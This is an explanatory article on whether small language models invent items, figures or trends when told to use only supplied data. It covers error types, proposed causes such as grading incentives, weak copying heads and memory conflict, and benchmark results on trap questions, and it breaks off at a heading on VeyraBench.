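# Whether small language models invent items or statistics when told to use only a supplied dataset

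## What counts as inventing an item or a figure

People often give a language model a list, a table or a set of documents and tell it to answer from that material alone. The model may still add an item, figure or trend that the material does not contain. Researchers usually call such additions hallucinations or fabrications. Here, the narrower term *invention* means stating an item, figure or trend that the supplied data neither contain nor imply.

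Small language models, the kind that fit on a laptop or a phone, do invent items or statistics when told to use only a supplied dataset, often at high rates. In *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, Kasner and Dušek (2024) found at least one error of meaning in more than 80% of the texts that the open models Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr wrote from data records, although that figure covers all factual errors, not only additions. Size alone is a poor predictor of how often a model invents. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had nine models turn short sets of facts into sentences. The larger models were generally more faithful to the facts, but Qwen3.5 9B averaged 4.84 on a five-point scale, while the much larger Llama 4 Scout averaged 4.77.

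### How a model writes from a prompt

A language model is a program that predicts text one token at a time. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single digit. The prompt is the text the model receives before it starts to write. Here it contains the instruction, the supplied data and the question. From the prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, often the most probable, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation with the longer text. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, write each step as P(next token | tokens so far, C, Q), the probability of the next token given the tokens already written, the supplied text C and the question Q.

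Parameters are the numbers that turn the prompt into those probabilities. Training adjusts them on a very large body of text until the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. Facts in the training text leave traces in the parameters, and an instruction to use only the supplied data does not remove them. Zhang and colleagues give an example with a supplied text about "Paris 2024", where the parameters make "Tokyo" the more likely next word but the supplied text makes "Paris" more likely. They measure how strongly a supplied text affects the model by computing the next-token probabilities with and without the text, then taking the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets. The divergence is 0 when the sets are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. A value near 0 means the supplied text barely changed what the model was going to write.

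Language models generate figures the same way they generate words. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the Gemma 4 models split numbers into digits, so they write "102" as a 1, a 0 and a 2, each with its own probability. This process neither copies a cell from the table as a unit nor checks the finished number against the table, so a wrong figure reads as smoothly as a right one.

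### What makes a model small

Researchers define "small" differently. *Less Is More* (2026), on building language models into a mobile app, sets the limit at fewer than 3 billion parameters. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 12 billion but includes some models of about 20 billion. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and answers one user quickly enough to be practical, which in 2025 included most models below 10 billion parameters. According to *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* (2026), most published upper limits fall between about 5 and 10 billion. Here, a small model means one with up to about 10 billion parameters. Size labels in individual studies may not match this definition. For example, Kochelka and colleagues put the 9-billion-parameter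 Qwen model in a "medium" group with a 31-billion-parameter model.

One reason to use small language models is that they take fewer resources to run. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* estimates that running a model of 70 to 175 billion parameters takes 10 to 30 times as much time, energy and computation as running one of 7 billion. Another reason is privacy. *On-device System of Compositional Multi-tasking in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model of 1 to 3 billion parameters can run on the phone itself, so messages and other private data never leave it. Such models already ship in consumer products. *As We May Search* (2026) cites Chrome, which uses Gemini Nano to summarise text locally, and Apple Intelligence. Storing each parameter with fewer bits makes models easier to run on such devices. Google DeepMind used this method to cut the memory that its smallest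 Gemma 4 model needs from 4.6 gigabytes to 0.8.

A single parameter count can mislead. Many models use every parameter for every token, but a mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into blocks and uses only a few blocks for each token. Gemma 4 26B-A4B has 26 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active for each token. The active count largely determines the model's speed, and the total determines how much it can store. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) compares this model with Gemma 4 E4B, which uses about as many parameters per token and takes about as much computation to run. The 26-billion-parameter model holds substantially more knowledge, but it needs 52 gigabytes of memory before compression, compared with 9 for E4B, so it is not small in the sense used here.

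How two models compare in size can depend on whether total or active parameters are counted. Llama 4 Scout has about 109 billion parameters in total and 17 billion active ones, so the Qwen model that outscored it was a twelfth of its size by the total count and about half by the active count. Sources also differ on the total for E4B. Google DeepMind gives 8 billion, of which 4.5 billion are "effective" and most of the rest are in lookup tables, while *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* lists about 4 billion.

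### Six shops and seven errors

Suppose a prompt lists six shops with their visitors for the year, in thousands: Harbour 90, Station 80, Market 70, Mill 60, Park 55 and Bridge 45. It also gives the shops' combined visitors for each quarter: 102, 98, 101 and 99 thousand. The user asks for a short report and adds, "Use only these data." The model could go wrong in at least seven ways.

| Output | Kind of error | What the data show |
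|---|---|---|
| "Castle, the seventh shop, had the fewest visitors." | Invented item | Six shops, none of them called Castle |
| "Average spend was 14 dollars." | Invented figure | No amounts of money |
| "Visits grew steadily." | Invented trend | A fall, a rise and another fall |
| "Harbour opened in 1994." (true, but not in the list) | Memory leakage | No opening dates |
| "The shops had 410 thousand visitors in all." | Miscalculation | 102 + 98 + 101 + 99 = 400 |
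| "Station had 90 thousand visitors." | Misreading | 90 belongs to Harbour; Station had 80 |
| A list of all the shops that leaves out Park | Omission | Park, with 55 thousand visitors |

A statement is grounded if the data support it, even if it does not appear in them word for word. "The shops averaged 100 thousand visitors a quarter" is not in the prompt, but it follows from the four totals. The wrong sum of 410 is a failed derivation of this kind, and a reader can correct it from the list. The figure of "14 dollars" cannot be corrected this way, because the list contains no data on spending. The invented trend is a less clear case, since the quarterly totals do show whether visits grew. It differs from a misreading, which would misplace a real value, because no shop or run of quarters in the list shows steady growth. Memory leakage is a form of invention in which the model answers from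 what it learned in training.

Stricter instructions change what counts as invention. Kochelka and colleagues gave their models facts as triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object, and told them to "Use ONLY the information given in the triples." In the same prompt, they forbade inference beyond the literal content. Even the correct quarterly average would break that rule.

Studies of data-to-text, the task of writing prose from tables or records, classify errors in similar ways. In *Faithful Low-Resource Data-to-Text Generation through Cycle Training* (2023), annotators separately counted contradictions of the data, hallucinations and missing information. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) uses the labels incorrect, not checkable, misleading and other. The label "misleading" covers a problem that is not among the seven errors.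 For example, "Visits rose from 98 to 101 thousand" is accurate, but it gives a false impression if it is the only remark on the year.

Errors are harder to sort in practice than a table suggests. For *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, Thomson and Reiter (2020) asked three annotators to mark every error in 21 computer-written basketball reports. They found 418, about 20 per report, including 184 wrong numbers and 105 wrong names. In one example, which resembles the misreading of Station, a sentence credits Lou Williams with Solomon Hill's 30 points and 6 rebounds. An annotator could mark two wrong numbers or one wrong name, and the guidelines asked for whichever gave fewer errors. The number of "invented figures" counted can therefore depend on the marking rule.

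Judge models, which are language models that score the output of other models, can also disagree about the errors they find. Kochelka and colleagues had two of them label the same sentences. Kimi K3 flagged unsupported information at most a third as often as DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview did, but it reported three to four times as many omissions in every language except Upper Sorbian, a minority language of eastern Germany. A low overall faithfulness score is also weak evidence that a model often invents information, because the score combines different kinds of failure. For the three smallest models, Kimi K3 found text in the wrong language, or facts copied without being turned into a sentence, in 21% to 35% of outputs, but unsupported information in only 4% to 13%.

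Checking the format of a model's output does not help much in detecting invented items or figures. *Less Is More* notes that a small model on a phone may return valid JSON, a standard format for structured data, with the wrong values in it.

### True in the world, absent from the data

The model broke the instruction by giving the Harbour shop's opening date, which is true but not in the dataset. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes faithfulness, which is consistency with the supplied source, from factuality, which is agreement with the world. It also separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which cannot be confirmed or refuted from the source. In one of its examples, the table gives the Houston Rockets 18 wins and 5 losses, but the generated report gives 18 and 4, which is an intrinsic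 error. Another generated sentence credits Houston with two straight wins, which may well be true but is extrinsic because the table has no information on it. Of the shop errors, "visits grew steadily" is intrinsic, while the average spend and the opening date are extrinsic.

A statement can also be faithful to the supplied data but false. Kochelka and colleagues deliberately altered some of their facts, and one prompt dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013. Llama 4 Scout was instructed to preserve every date exactly as given, but it wrote 1620, the correct year. Under the experiment's rules that was an error, and a sentence with 2013 would have received full marks.

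Thomson and Reiter chose the opposite rule. Their annotators marked only untrue statements as errors, whether or not the system's input covered them. If a system with no fixture list correctly guessed that the Phoenix Suns would next play away to the Boston Celtics, the sentence passed. Thomson and Reiter argue that this rule is closer to what users want and spares annotators from looking up facts they already know. They also point out that if the data record only that the Memphis Grizzlies played at home, a strict rule makes it an error to say the game was in Memphis, though that is nearly always right. Their reasoning suits a newspaper, whose readers care about what happened, better than it suits a "use only these data" instruction, because a user who gives that instruction usually wants to trace every statement back to the data.

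Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that people should state the standard of truth before calling an output a hallucination. Suppose a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries would count this as an error, but one who tests general knowledge might not. Liu and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to specify a reference world (what counts as true), a view (which part of it the model can see) and a conflict policy (which source wins when two disagree). Each claim in the output is then true, false or unknown, and the output is a hallucination if at least one claim is false.

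For the six shops, the reference world is the list, which the model sees in full and which overrides anything learned in training. The claim that "visits grew steadily" is therefore false. Whether the average spend is 14 dollars is unknown, so that figure would not be a hallucination under the definition of Liu and colleagues. It is still an invention if the user told the model to use only the supplied data, because the user thereby ruled out every statement the list does not support.

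## Why a model might invent, and why size might matter

Researchers have proposed at least five reasons why a model might invent an average spend of 14 dollars for the six shops. The scoring of its answers may have rewarded guessing. The model may be poor at copying from the prompt, or facts from its training may override the supplied data. A small model may have learned to answer too readily by imitating a larger one. Finally, the request may require more information than the data contain. Several of these causes can affect the same answer, and they lead to different predictions about the effect of model size.

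The evidence for these explanations also differs in strength. The strongest evidence comes from interventions, in which researchers change one thing in a model, its training data or its prompt and compare the outputs. The rest is argument, or comparison between models that differ in many ways at once.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this rule encourages models to guess. An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while declining to answer earns 0, so guessing has the higher average score whenever p is above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined graded answers this way. Developers want their models to do well on such benchmarks,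 so the later stages of training may preserve guessing when they ought to remove it.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is a penalty for wrong answers. The instructions state a confidence threshold t, and each error costs t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points, which is above zero only if p exceeds t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The paper prints 2 for this threshold, which does not match its own formula.) A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. At 75% it breaks even, and at 60% it loses 0.6 points, so it should abstain.

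Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary grading still rewards a guess when a model searches documents and finds no clear answer, but their proof assumes that abstaining earns no points. On questions whose correct answer is "not in the data", abstaining earns the point and the incentive reverses. A model trained on few such questions would have had little incentive to learn when to abstain.

This account of grading is an argument, and no experiment has isolated the effect of grading. Vempala, in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, calls the joint work "entirely theoretical". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post on the same research, illustrates the argument with results from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions without supplied data. The model o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini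 abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors. But the two models differ in much more than how OpenAI graded them.

Another part of the theory concerns the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model whose probabilities match its training text must make errors on facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this part by training very simple models, which predict each word from the one before, on 5,000 film records. Raising the share of facts that appeared once raised the rate of false records, and duplicating some training examples lowered it. Models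 with more capacity also invented less. These experiments explain false statements about films better than false figures about a table in the prompt.

It is unclear from the grading argument whether small models should invent more than large ones. A small model is right less often, so if it always answers, it will make more errors than a large one. But OpenAI argues that it may be easier for a small model to identify the questions it can't answer. A model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one with some ability has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

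### Weak copying from the prompt

To report that Station had 80 thousand visitors, a model has to copy the "80" from the prompt into its answer. It does this with attention heads, small components that work in parallel in every layer of the network. At each step, a head assigns a weight to every earlier token and passes on information mainly from the tokens with the largest weights.

A few heads do most of the copying. To find them, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked the model about it. They scored each head by the share of the hidden sentence's tokens that it copied. A head counted as copying a token if it put its largest weight on that token while the model was writing it. Only about 3% to 6% of heads averaged more than 0.1, the threshold for what they call a retrieval head.

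When they then switched off 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of all heads, every model's score on the hidden-sentence test fell below 50%. Switching off the same number of other heads did much less harm. In one example, the hidden sentence said that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. With some retrieval heads off, the model mentioned the sandwich but left out the park. With all of them off, it invented a fluent answer, recommending the Golden Gate Bridge instead.

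The same thing happens when models write longer answers from documents. In *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025) switched off up to 100 retrieval heads in Llama 2 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The more heads they switched off, the less faithful the answers became, and the mix of errors resembled that of the intact models. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) reports that models without these heads lose track of names, format requirements and their own reasoning. In *DeCoRe*, Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024) made models more faithful by lowering the probability of tokens that a copy of the model with its retrieval heads switched off also favoured. When the correct answer in a passage had been swapped for another, this raised the share of cases in which Llama 3 8B gave the passage's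 answer from 60.6% to 66.1%.

These experiments establish that damaged copying causes invention. It is less certain whether copying failures explain why undamaged models invent, but there is some direct evidence. Wu and colleagues found that when intact models invented an answer in the hidden-sentence test, the retrieval heads put most of their weight on the first token of the text, which held nothing useful. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) reports that the heads involved also change from one token to the next, so a fixed list of them is only an approximation.

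If small models invent more because they copy poorly, they should have fewer or weaker retrieval heads. The share of such heads was much the same in all the models that Wu and colleagues tested, but the smallest had 6 billion parameters. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) looks at models with only 0.6 billion. The models with wider heads had about as many retrieval heads as the others, but each head contained more parameters, and these models retrieved hidden text better. Models of the same size can therefore differ in how well they copy, depending on their design.

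Copying can also improve without a larger model. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) gave models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters a component that can copy an earlier token. Each token's probability is then a weighted average of its usual probability and the probability of copying it, with weights the model sets at each step. On a test of finding a seven-digit number in filler text, the component raised success from 49.7% to 54.8% in models with a standard design, and from 14.3% to 99.4% in models whose layers each cover only the last 256 tokens. Ordinary small models evidently copy less well than they could, although finding a number is a different skill from not inventing one.

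More surprisingly, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) found in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* that a larger model compensated less than a smaller one when retrieval heads were switched off. They tested Pythia, a family of research models trained on the same text in the same order, with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model has to copy "Mary". They measured Mary's lead over John in logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities, and switched off retrieval heads until the heads' own contribution to that lead had dropped by 0.5. The rest of the network made up the entire loss in the model with 410 million parameters, but about 0.38 of the 0.5 remained in the model with 12 billion.

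The reason is another kind of head, which lowers the score of a name the model has just copied. Small Pythia models rely on these heads more. When the model copies less, these heads also suppress less, and the two changes largely cancel out. Storing the retrieval heads at low precision, as phone software often does with whole models, gave a similar result in the 410-million-parameter model. The contribution of ten heads fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54. This is evidence against the idea that small models are especially fragile, but it does not show that they copy well when intact.

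Another study points the opposite way. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) gave small models passages containing the answers to questions they had failed to answer unaided. Their success rose with size but stayed low: 0% at 360 million parameters, 10.0% at 1.5 billion, 12.8% at 3 billion and 14.6% at 7 billion. In most of the failures, the output had almost nothing to do with the passage. These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Pandey required an exact match with the expected answer, and a more lenient count raises the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate to about 21%. Pandey also chose passages because they contained the words of the answer, but such a passage may not answer the question. For example, it can contain "1994" without giving the opening date of anything. However, leaving out the 15% of passages with the lowest scores barely changed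 the results.

Irrelevant text in the prompt can also weaken a correct answer. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, asked models to complete "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers are useful" in front lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1. They traced part of the effect to a small set of heads, mostly different from the retrieval heads. Preventing about ten of them from reading the irrelevant text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy. The rows of a table are a milder case, since they usually concern the same subject as the question. A sentence about the capital of France, for example, raised the logit of "Berlin" by 1.8.

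To give a correct total or count, a model must calculate as well as copy. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tested a Qwen and a Gemma model on long lists of records. The models picked the correct next entry 69% to 100% of the time when they reasoned step by step, but gave the correct final answer only 13% to 29% of the time when they had to answer at once. These percentages measure different things, but they suggest that a model can read every row correctly and still produce a wrong figure.

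### Memory against the prompt

A model that never learned when Harbour opened cannot leak the date from memory into its answer. Small models store fewer facts, so they should leak less if competition from memory is the only factor.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested whether 31 models of 124 million to 32 billion parameters would answer from memory or from the text they were given. For example, they told each model that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked it for Poland's capital. Larger models answered from memory more often. Across six kinds of fact, the rank correlation between model size and answering from memory was +0.53, where 0 would mean no relation and +1 a perfect one.

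Some of the small models followed the prompt only because they could not produce the correct answer. When the prompt contained no false statement, GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters still failed to name any book's author correctly. Capitals are a fairer test because most models above 1.4 billion parameters can name them. The correlation for capitals was a little lower, at +0.48.

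Other factors had at least as much influence as size. The later stages of training reduced Qwen3 models' reliance on memory by 12.7 percentage points on average, but increased it by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3. Just rewording the question changed the share of answers Qwen3-14B gave from memory by 95 points.

How the supplied text presents a false fact also affects whether a model follows it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts two earlier studies. In one, researchers swapped a single name in a passage, and models still answered from memory 47% of the time. In the other, models read a fluent passage written to support the false fact, and they followed it 96% of the time. Models rely more on memory when prompts are longer, according to *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025). *Task Matters* (2025) finds that conflict between the supplied text and a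 model's memory lowers performance on every kind of task except those that need no knowledge.

One result contradicts the prediction about size. On the passages with swapped answers that Gema and colleagues used, Llama 3 70B followed the passage 76.1% of the time and Llama 3 8B 60.6%. The larger model surely knew more of the original answers, so something else, perhaps better copying or instruction-following, must have outweighed that knowledge.

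In all these tests the prompt contradicts the model's memory, much as the altered facts that Kochelka and colleagues put in their triples do. A user with a table more often finds that information is missing. The list of shops has no spending figures, and a model with no memory of these shops can still write "14 dollars". So even if small models leak less from memory, they don't necessarily invent less.

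### Learning from a larger model's answers

Developers often train small models on text that larger models wrote. Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, tested whether this encourages guessing. They reasoned that a small model cannot distinguish which of the larger model's answers rest on knowledge it lacks, so training on those answers teaches it to give a specific answer even when it lacks the knowledge to support one.

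Wee and Baghdadi used two LLaMA models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and a large set of trivia questions. Each model first answered the training questions. They kept its correct answers and replaced the wrong ones with "I don't know", so each model had a training set based on the questions it had answered correctly. They then trained one version of the 7-billion-parameter model on its own set and another on the larger model's set, and tested both on 17,524 new questions. The table gives the results after the fifth and last round of training.

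| Training examples from | Wrong | Correct | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 7-billion model itself | 426 | 6,614 | 10,484 |
| The 13-billion model | 1,134 | 7,475 | 8,915 |

In the last round, the larger model's examples raised the number of wrong answers by 166% and the number of correct answers by 13%. Over all five rounds, the increase in wrong answers ranged from 44% to 234% and averaged 125%. The second version is therefore better under ordinary grading but worse with the 3-point penalty from the grading argument, scoring 4,073 points (7,475 − 3 × 1,134) against the first version's 5,336 (6,614 − 3 × 426).

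This is an intervention, but its result can be explained in two ways. The larger model knew more, so its set contained fewer examples of "I don't know". That alone may have taught the small model to abstain less often, regardless of which facts it lacked. The experiment did not include a comparison with equal numbers of "I don't know" examples, which would have separated the two explanations. It also tested recall of trivia, so it is only plausible that the result extends to supplied data. A small model might learn a similar habit from a larger model's reports if they contained conclusions that the small model could not derive from the data.

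### Pressure from the request

A dataset cannot always supply what a user asks for. A user might ask for the ten busiest shops when the data lists only six, or for the "key trends" in four quarterly totals that rise and fall with no clear trend.

Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, asked models to list 25 items where far fewer exist, such as the five colours of the Olympic rings. The models answered from memory, without supplied data. When they ran out of correct answers, they repeated earlier items or invented new ones, which Ivgi and colleagues call fallback behaviours.

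Small Pythia models mostly repeated themselves, while larger ones invented more. When asked to list the works of people who do not exist, Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters invented about 15% of their items, and larger ones invented more than 30%. Within a single answer, Pythia 12B almost always listed the correct items first, then invented some, and then began to repeat itself.

Small models would therefore invent less, but only because they start repeating themselves sooner. This prediction may not hold for the small models of 2026. Ivgi and colleagues found that training a model on more text, or training it to follow instructions, also shifted it from repetition towards invention. Pythia models were trained on 300 billion tokens. Qwen3 was trained on a reported 36 trillion, according to Fouilhé and colleagues, which is 120 times as many. A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters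 may well behave like a much larger Pythia model.

The same pattern remained when Ivgi and colleagues removed the demand for 25 items from the prompt. When they told the models to list only facts they were sure of and then stop, Pythia and OLMo, another open family, changed little, while Llama 2 and especially Llama 3 stopped early much more often. The share of invented items still grew with model size. These experiments support the idea that models invent when they run out of material, but they give less support to the idea that demanding a set number of items causes the invention. Asking for more items than a supplied list contains would be a closer test. Requests such as "key trends" could plausibly also pressure a model to invent, but no comparable experiment has tested this.

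### Rival predictions about size

| Proposed cause | Evidence from interventions | Prediction for small models |
|---|---|---|
| Grading that rewards guessing | None for grading itself; some for the related claim about rare facts | Unclear: more wrong guesses, but perhaps limits that are easier to recognise |
| Weak copying | Strong, including on answers from supplied documents | More invention if they copy less well |
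| Memory against the prompt | Strong for contradictions, weaker for gaps | Less leakage |
| Learning from a larger model's answers | One experiment, on trivia | More invention, if they had such training |
| Pressure from the request | Partial, on lists from memory | More repetition and less invention, unless long training removes the difference |

The choice of question can help to tell these causes apart. If a model gives the wrong number of visitors for Station, which is in the list, the most likely cause is weak copying. If the list has the wrong opening date for a famous shop and the model writes the true one, it is drawing on memory. If the question is about average spend at six fictional shops, the model has nothing to copy or remember, so a precise dollar figure suggests a habit of guessing or pressure from the request.

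## Questions about things the documents do not contain

A trap question asks for something that the supplied data do not contain. The only correct response is to abstain, because any specific answer is an invention. With the list of six shops, a researcher could ask how many visitors the Castle shop had, although no such shop is on the list. The researcher could also ask for the average spend at Harbour, which is on the list but has no spending figure.

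Trap questions, which the documents do not answer, are easy to score because a program can check whether the model abstained, without a judge model. If the data are fictional, the model also cannot know the answer from its training. A model that declines every question would get a perfect score on traps alone, so researchers mix in questions that the data do answer. *ExtractBench* (2026) applies the same idea to filling in forms from documents. It counts a value in a field that should be empty as a hallucination, and a failure to extract a value that the document contains as an omission.

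The two largest sets of results on trap questions conflict. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 models. All of them invented some answers, and the median model did so on about a quarter of the trap questions. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) found no inventions in 5,760 answers to trap questions from five models.

### Documents made from a database

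Roig, who works for the enterprise AI company Kamiwaza AI, calls the method RIKER. It starts from the answers, whereas most tests of this kind start from existing documents, for which people then write questions and answers. A program fills a database with fictional people, companies and properties, then inserts these facts into document templates. No language model writes any of the text, and the database holds the correct answer to every question.

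The smallest collection in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) has 110 documents: 10 leases, 44 reports by sales agents and 56 staff evaluations. The same agent can appear in all three types, as in a real company's files. The model receives the whole collection in its prompt. Some questions are about one fact in one document, such as the monthly rent in a lease. Others require combining documents, for example to count a landlord's leases.

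About a tenth of the questions in that study's main test are traps. Some are about people or companies that appear in no document but have plausible names, taken from the unused part of the program's name list. The expected answer to these is "Unknown". Others are about an optional detail that a particular document lacks, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause, and the expected answer is "N/A". A program compares the model's answers with the key and accepts equivalent wordings. The invention rate, which Roig calls fabrication, is the share of both kinds of trap that the model gets wrong.

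The first study covered 33 models. The larger one covered 35 open-weight models (ones whose parameters anyone can download), ranging from 1 billion to several hundred billion parameters. These 35 models processed 172 billion tokens, almost all of them prompt text. Each model answered every question eight times at each of four temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token.

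### Small models and their larger relatives

The table gives results for prompts of about 32,000 tokens. The invention rate is the lowest that each model reached at any temperature. "Facts located" is the share of single-document questions that the model answered correctly at the temperature where its overall accuracy was highest.

| Model | Parameters | Invention rate | Facts located |
|---|---|---|---|
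| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 47% | 15% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | 42% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 40% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 50% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 27% | 95% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4 billion | 57% | 80% |
| Qwen3 4B, 2507 release | 4 billion | 25% | 88% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8 billion | 27% | 82% |
| Qwen3 14B | 14 billion | 21% | 83% |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | 21% | 91% |
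| Granite 4.0 H Micro | 3 billion | 53% | 46% |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 7 billion (1 billion active) | 78% | 47% |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | 32 billion (9 billion active) | 43% | 68% |
| GLM 4.5 | 355 billion (32 billion active) | 1.2% | 98% |

As a group, small models invented answers about twice as often as larger ones. The nine models with up to 10 billion parameters had a median rate of 46%, ranging from 25% to 78%, while the other 26 had a median of 21%. Only seven of the 35 models stayed below 10%. The smallest of these, Qwen3 Next, has 80 billion parameters, although only 3 billion are active for each token.

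However, the two groups overlap widely. The 2507 release of Qwen3 4B invented half as often as Llama 3.1 70B, which is more than 17 times its size. Roig concludes that a model's family predicts invention better than its size does, and that resistance to invention comes mostly from training. The strongest evidence for the role of training is that the later release of Qwen3 4B had an invention rate 32 percentage points lower than the earlier one, which is the same size. By contrast, the rates of the later 4B release and the 8B, 14B and 32B models all lie within 7 points of each other, although the largest has eight times as many parameters as the smallest.

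The differences between the Llama models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters could be due to chance. The published percentages are consistent with 126 traps and eight answers to each. If a model tends to repeat its answer to the same trap, the margin of error for rates near 45% is about 9 points either way. Roig describes the rates of the 8- and 405-billion-parameter models as comparable, but the 13-point gap between them is probably real and favours the larger model.

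The smallest GLM model in the study, GLM 4.5 Air, has 106 billion parameters, so the GLM results also don't show that a small model from a good family would invent little.

### Locating facts and resisting invention

Among the Llama models, the share of facts located rose steadily with size, from 15% to 95%, but the invention rate showed no such trend. Roig argues from results like these that locating facts and resisting invention are separate abilities. The clearest example is the contrast between Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air. At its best, Llama answered 90% of the single-document questions correctly, and GLM answered 91%, so a test without traps would have rated them about the same. But Llama invented answers to 50% of the traps, and GLM to only 3%.

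Roig also calls the two abilities "weakly correlated", which understates the relationship. Across the 35 models in the study, the correlation between the share of facts located and the invention rate is about −0.7. Models that are better at locating facts usually invent less, but there are large exceptions.

The exceptions make sense because a model that copies facts accurately can still invent an answer when the documents don't contain one. To avoid this, it has to recognise that the fact is missing and then abstain.

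A low invention rate can also be a sign that a model is failing in general. Llama 3.2 1B's invention rate fell from 47% to 28% when the prompt grew to 128,000 tokens, but in Roig's first study it found only 8% of facts at that length. If a model avoids most traps but also fails most answerable questions, it is probably declining many questions regardless of what the documents contain.

### Longer prompts and higher temperatures

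Most models invented more when they had more documents to read. Of the 26 models that Roig tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, 19 had a higher invention rate at the longer length. The rate for GLM 4.5 rose from 1.2% to 3.2%. At 200,000 tokens, the rate for some models rose sharply. GLM 4.6 invented answers 7% of the time at 32,000 tokens, 14% at 128,000 and 70% at 200,000. The rates for Qwen3 Next at the same lengths were 7%, 8% and 10%.

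No model was below 10% at 200,000 tokens, but Roig tested only 11 models at that length. Five models were below 10% at 128,000 tokens, and Qwen3 Next was the only one of them that Roig also tested at 200,000.

Longer prompts had mixed effects on small models. Among the six tested at 128,000 tokens, the rate of invention rose for Llama 3.2 3B (42% to 57%), Granite Tiny (78% to 86%) and the later Qwen3 4B (25% to 30%). It fell for Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and Granite Micro. A longer prompt can also make a small model less accurate overall. The later Qwen3 4B invented about as often at 200,000 tokens as at 32,000, but its accuracy across all questions fell from 79% to 52%.

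Temperature had much less influence. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most probable token, and at higher settings it picks less probable ones more often. Many developers set the temperature to 0, hoping to keep the model to the facts. Roig compared four settings (0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1) in 90 combinations of model, prompt length and hardware. The invention rate was lowest at 0 in 42 combinations and at a higher setting in the other 48.

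Roig takes this as evidence that higher temperatures reduce invention for most models. But three of the four temperatures tested were above 0, so if temperature made no difference, one of those three should have come out best in about 67 of the 90 combinations. Temperature 0 came out best more often than chance would predict. The differences are also small. For the nine small models at 32,000 tokens, choosing the temperature with the fewest inventions instead of the one with the highest overall accuracy lowered the invention rate by at most 1.2 percentage points.

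A temperature of 0 also made some models more likely to repeat themselves on long prompts until they reached the output limit. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B did this in 14% of its answers at a temperature of 0 and 2% at a temperature of 1. These loops probably had little effect on the invention rates, because in the first study they occurred mostly on questions that required combining documents and rarely on traps.

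### VeyraBench and its count of zero

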